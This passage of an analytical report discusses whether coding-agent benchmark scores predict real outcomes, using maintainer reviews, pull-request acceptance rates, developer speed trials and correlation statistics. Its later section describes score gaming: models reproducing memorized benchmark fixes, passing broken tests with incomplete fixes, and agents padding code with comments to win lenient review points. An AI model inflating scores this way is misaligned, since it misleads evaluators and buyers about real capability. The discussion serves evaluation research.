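Which outcome to use depends on what the score is meant to show. Whether code is accepted is a suitable outcome for a score of mergeable code, such as FrontierCode's, while a buyer who wants to cut costs needs data on time. Gorinova and colleagues describe defect signals such as reverts and incident reports as "closest to ground truth but delayed and confounded".

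The outcome also has to be measured independently of the score. If the same language model grades readability in the benchmark and labels patches as acceptable or not, the score and the outcome will agree partly because both reflect the model's biases.

### Maintainers' verdicts on patches that pass the tests

In March, METR (2026) published a comparison of test results with maintainers' judgments. Four maintainers of three SWE-bench Verified projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 patches by five AI models, 265 of which had passed the benchmark's tests. They decided whether to merge each patch or request changes, without being told whether a person or a model had written it.

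The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had merged, and accepted only 68%. To allow for this strictness, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so that 34% becomes 50%. The adjusted rates were still an average of 24.2 percentage points below the pass rates (standard error 2.7), compared with 34.9 points before the adjustment. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass. Reasons for rejection included poor style, damage to other code and failure to fix the problem.

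Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor would normally revise the patch after review, so the gap doesn't measure a fixed limit on what the models can do. METR also counted every patch that failed the tests as unacceptable. It found a valid patch among the failures for only one of the 27 issues it checked, but OpenAI's audit suggests that the tests wrongly reject solutions more often than that. If so, the true gap is somewhat smaller.

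METR's results suggest that the gap differs between models, so even someone who only wants to rank them may not be able to ignore it. The table gives each model's 50% time horizon, first by the tests and then by the maintainers' decisions.

| Model | Patches that passed | Horizon by tests | Horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 min | 8 min |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 min | 2 min |
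| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 min | 4 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 min | 6 min |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 min | 2 min |

GPT-5 ranks second by test results but ties for last by the judgments of maintainers, who found its code quality much weaker than that of the Anthropic models. The rank correlation between the two horizons is 0.46, but with five models its 95% interval runs from about −0.7 to 0.95. METR also warns that these horizons are unstable because the tasks cover a narrow range of lengths. Still, this disagreement is a reason to consider adding a quality component to a pass rate, since maintainers evidently care about something the tests miss. We can't tell from it whether any particular quality tool detects the same thing.

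### Acceptance rates in the field

On GitHub, developers propose a change by opening a pull request, which someone with access to the project can merge or close. In *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0*, Li, Zhang and Hassan (2025) collected 456,535 pull requests by five coding agents. They report acceptance rates of 35% to 64% and contrast these with success rates above 70% for the best systems on SWE-bench Verified.

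The acceptance rates come from a much smaller set, the 7,122 pull requests in projects with more than 500 stars (GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks). The figures in the paper's table differ slightly from those in its text. The last column below is recalculated from the paper's table and excludes requests that were neither accepted nor rejected, which were presumably still open.

| Author | Accepted | Rejected | Accepted, of those decided |
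|---|---|---|---|
| People | 76.8% | 16.1% | 83% |
| OpenAI Codex | 65.3% | 21.3% | 75% |
| Claude Code | 52.5% | 32.7% | 62% |
| Cursor | 51.4% | 21.5% | 71% |
| Devin | 48.9% | 48.4% | 50% |
| GitHub Copilot | 38.2% | 32.1% | 54% |

Cursor overtakes Claude Code in the last column, and Copilot overtakes Devin. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026) used a later version of the data and kept only closed requests that someone other than the creator had reviewed or commented on. Copilot's acceptance rate in that sample was 68%. Some of the increase may come from a better product, but some probably comes from the change of filter.

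Even a well-defined acceptance rate measures something different from a benchmark pass rate. A benchmark gives every agent the same tasks, each with a known solution, whereas in real projects people choose what to give each agent and can discard bad results before opening a pull request. Documentation made up 21.3% of Codex's pull requests and 7.8% of people's, and projects accepted 88.6% of Codex's documentation changes. That implies an acceptance rate of about 59% for the rest of its work. If documentation had made up the same share of Codex's pull requests as of people's, its overall acceptance rate would have been about 61% instead of 65%. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) also found higher acceptance for maintenance work than for new features and bug fixes.

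Pull requests are often rejected for reasons that have little to do with the code. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites a hand-labelled sample in which the main reasons were reviewers abandoning the request, duplicates, and failing builds or tests. Acceptance doesn't always follow careful review either. Li and colleagues found no explicit review on 58.2% of the agents' requests, and the median accepted Codex request closed in 18 minutes. People's own acceptance rate, 76.8%, is a better yardstick for agents than 100%. On a benchmark built from merged fixes, by contrast, the original human authors automatically get a perfect score.

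### A model that disappeared for 19 days

A better comparison would keep the developers the same and change only the model. A US export control directive did roughly that in June 2026, when it cut off all customers' access to Claude Fable 5 for 19 days. Most of its users moved to Opus 4.8, which had scored 69.2% on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified. Fable 5 had scored 80.0%. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) compared 297 Fable 5 users with 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5. It estimated that access to Fable 5 raised the share of pull requests merged within a week by 1.4 percentage points (95% interval −1.4 to 4.3).

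Hua concludes that benchmark gains didn't lead to more finished work. The suspension alone is weak evidence for this, because about 93% of these developers' requests were already being merged before Fable 5 came out. On SWE-Bench Pro, Fable 5 failed 35% fewer tasks than Opus 4.8. If it had cut the unmerged 7% by the same proportion, the merge rate would have risen by about 2.6 points, which is well inside the interval.

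The results of five ordinary model upgrades are harder to reconcile with such a gain. The merge rate fell by 0.9 points after developers switched, and the upper end of the interval is a gain of only 0.2 points. However, developers chose whether to switch. Merges are also a limited measure of quality. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests from the suspension study, authors had merged 95% of the pull requests themselves, so a merge mostly shows that the author considered the work finished. The upgrade data contained only 16 reverts before the switch and 2 after it, which is too few to compare defects.

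Developers' choices in the same data are hard to interpret. Fable 5 appeared in 82.3% of the group's pull requests during its first three days but in 26.9% after access returned. Its users may have found Opus 4.8 good enough, or they may have avoided Fable 5 because of its price or usage limits.

### Time saved

In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial of how AI affects developer speed. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (95% interval 2% to 39%), and the developers had overestimated how much it would help. Leading models at the time could already solve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified on their own.

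A second trial began that August with 57 developers, ten of them from the first. In February, METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced task times by 18% for the returning developers (interval: 38% reduction to 9% increase) and by 4% for the new ones (15% reduction to 9% increase). METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks the true speed-up is probably larger. Between 30% and 50% of the developers held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, probably the ones on which it helps most.

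Easier methods can overestimate how much time AI saves. METR (2026) had a language model read 5,305 transcripts from seven of its technical staff and estimate how long each task would have taken without AI. The estimated time savings ranged from a factor of 1.5 to 13, which METR treats as a soft upper bound. Using AI to build a dashboard that would take a week by hand saves a week only if somebody would have built it anyway. For this reason, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers in a survey how much more value they created with AI, instead of how much faster they worked.

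Comparing AI with no AI can't show whether a benchmark ranks models correctly. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot of a more suitable design, which randomly assigned people to use Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. They had eight hours of active work to make a model-training script run faster. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result, a speed-up of 1.8 times. A benchmark designer could compare many such speed-ups with differences in benchmark scores, but two models and one task provide only one data point.

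### Does a composite predict better than a pass rate?

All these studies concern pass rates or whole models, not composites with hand-set weights. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) comes closer to testing a composite. Hong tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, including the two at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index. That result concerns the level of the scores, but the index may still rank the models correctly.

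For a composite, the useful comparison is between the total and its best single component. Suppose that across many patches, correctness correlates 0.5 with maintainers' acceptance, quality correlates 0.3 with it, and the two correlate 0.2 with each other. With both components standardised, the correlations with acceptance are:

| Weights for correctness and quality | Correlation with acceptance |
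|---|---|
| 100/0 | 0.50 |
| 50/50 | 0.52 |
| 80/20 | 0.53 |
| 69/31 (the best possible) | 0.54 |

Quality adds a little, and about 140 independent patches would give an 80% chance of detecting its contribution. Distinguishing an 80/20 weighting from a 50/50 one would take far more data. Outcome data can therefore help a designer decide whether to include a component, but rarely exactly how much weight to give it.

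Using patches instead of models makes a large sample practical. It also changes the question, because a score that identifies the better patches from one model might still rank different models incorrectly.

### Why a dozen models are not enough

To find the uncertainty in a correlation r across n models, statisticians transform it with

z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r))

which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3). If a score correlates 0.6 with an outcome across 12 models, z is 0.693 and its standard error is 0.333. The 95% limits on z are 0.040 and 1.346, and converting them back gives correlations of 0.04 and 0.87. The score could be nearly useless or excellent. With 50 models, the interval would still run from 0.39 to 0.75, and models from the same family count for less than independent ones.

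Comparing two scores is harder. Suppose a composite correlates 0.6 with the outcome, a plain pass rate correlates 0.5, and the two scores correlate 0.9 with each other. A study would need about 107 models to have an 80% chance of showing that the composite predicts the outcome better.

Buyers mostly choose among models of similar strength, which weakens the correlation further. If the scores of the leading models have a spread u times that of all models, and the relationship is linear with constant scatter, the correlation among the leaders is

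r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

With r = 0.6 and u = 1/3, r′ is 0.24. Detecting a correlation that small takes about 131 models, many more than there are leading models at any one time.

Noise in the outcome lowers the correlation too. If maintainers review 100 patches per model and accept about half, each acceptance rate has a standard error of 5 percentage points. If the models' true rates also have a standard deviation of 5 points, the measured rates have a reliability of 0.5, and a true correlation of 0.6 would be measured as about 0.42.

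A designer can use less data to test a narrower claim, that the score puts two particular agents in the right order. Maintainers review both agents' patches for the same 100 tasks. If they accept only agent A's patch on 30 tasks and only agent B's on 15, A leads by 15 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 2 to 28. The designer can then check whether the score also put A ahead, but this doesn't show how well the score works for other agents.

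### When the score becomes a target

A score that predicts outcomes today may stop doing so once developers try to raise it. One cause is contamination, which contributed to SWE-bench Verified's loss of standing in 2026. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for up to 15 turns per task to test what they had memorized. All three reproduced an original fix or exact details of a task description.

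Faulty tests made contamination worse. In one task about type hints in the code checker pylint, the tests import a function called `get_annotation` that the description never mentions. A model that remembers the original fix passes even though one that solves the problem with a different function name fails. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible, and in at least one of them its written reasoning drew on knowledge of the later release. We can't tell from this how much of any model's total score came from memory. Epoch AI estimated that 5% to 10% of the benchmark's tasks are bad, compared with about 16% in OpenAI's audit.

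OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the replacement, but withdrew the recommendation after another audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken. The best pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. To reach 80.3%, a model that solved every sound task would still have to pass about a third of the broken ones. It could have memorized solutions to some of them, but some broken tasks have tests so weak that an incomplete fix passes.

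*Vibe Coding* (2026) treats the gap between Fable 5's scores on the two benchmarks, 95.0% on Verified and 80.0% on Pro, as a measure of inflation. But Pro's tasks are also longer and harder, so some drop would be normal even without contamination. New private tasks of matched difficulty would better separate the two explanations.

Developers can also train for a benchmark without having seen its answers. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (Shibaev, Kudrevskaia et al., 2026) tested seven public models that other teams had trained on records of agents fixing software issues. This training had raised their SWE-bench Verified scores by 13 to 33 points. The researchers gave the models three kinds of task from Django, the web framework that supplies 46% of SWE-bench Verified, and programming problems from LiveCodeBench. In 28 comparisons with the original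 models, the trained models did better in 10 and worse in 18.

The pattern is less uniform than those totals suggest:

| Task | Models that improved | Range of changes, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Write a Django method from its description | 6 of 7 | −47.1 to 4.7 |
| Complete a half-written Django method | 1 of 7 | −48.8 to 0.8 |
| Repair a broken Django method | 1 of 7 | −33.4 to 4.5 |
| LiveCodeBench problems | 2 of 7 | −8.5 to 2.1 |

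Many of the changes are small, and each model had only one attempt per problem. Two models sometimes failed to follow the output format, which probably explains some of the largest drops. The models had also been trained to work with tools, which the Django tests didn't provide. Even so, models that had become much better at fixing Django issues should have improved at repairing Django code, and six of the seven got worse. By Cronbach and Meehl's rule about coaching, the score rose without much improvement in the wider ability. All seven started from open models of 7 or 32 billion parameters, and Shibaev and colleagues accept that gains by frontier models across many benchmarks are better evidence of general progress.

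Developers can also raise a composite score by working on whichever component adds most to the total for the effort. If one more point on component i takes effort c_i and has weight w_i, this is the component with the highest w_i/c_i. Suppose a week's work on a ProjDevBench agent raises either execution by 2 points or review by 10. The first adds 1.6 to the total and the second adds 2, so a team competing for first place will work on the review.

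If those 10 points represent better code, and buyers would trade 4 points of review for 1 of execution, the team is doing what buyers want. The problem arises when teams can easily raise their review scores because the grader is lenient, for example by adding extra comments. If only some teams do this, review scores vary more, which increases the effective weight of review in the composite even though it has become less informative.

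*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) advises teams to track how closely a proxy follows independently measured quality instead of the rising score. For a composite, that means repeating the outcome check for each component after developers have had time to optimise. If review scores have risen by 10 points but maintainers accept no more patches than before, the designer should suspect a problem with the grader before concluding that the agents have improved.

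### Do the consequences of using a score affect its validity?

If a benchmark leads developers to produce worse code, one might call it harmful, invalid or both. Messick included the consequences of using a test in the evidence about its validity, while Borsboom and colleagues treated them as a separate matter. The education researcher James Popham argued in 1997 that test designers should study consequences, but that calling them part of validity confuses the question of whether a score is accurate. Lorrie Shepard defended including consequences in validity the same year, arguing that people adopt tests for a purpose and evaluators have to check whether the test serves it.

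For Messick, a bad consequence counts against validity only if it comes from a flaw in the measurement, such as an omitted part of the construct or an irrelevant influence on the scores. A clear example is agents commenting every line to earn style points.

SWE-bench's influence on research is more debatable. Shibaev and colleagues worry that its popularity draws effort towards issue fixing and away from other coding tasks. If the benchmark still measures issue fixing accurately, Popham would call this a harmful use of a valid score. On Shepard's view, the shift in effort would count against using the score as a general guide to which training methods work.

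Whether a score needs to be compared with outcomes outside the benchmark depends on the claim attached to it. A designer who only reports that an agent passed 60% of a fixed set of tests hasn't claimed that choosing it will bring good results. But someone who recommends buying the agent with the highest total is predicting that buyers will do better with it, and must check what happens to those who follow the advice.
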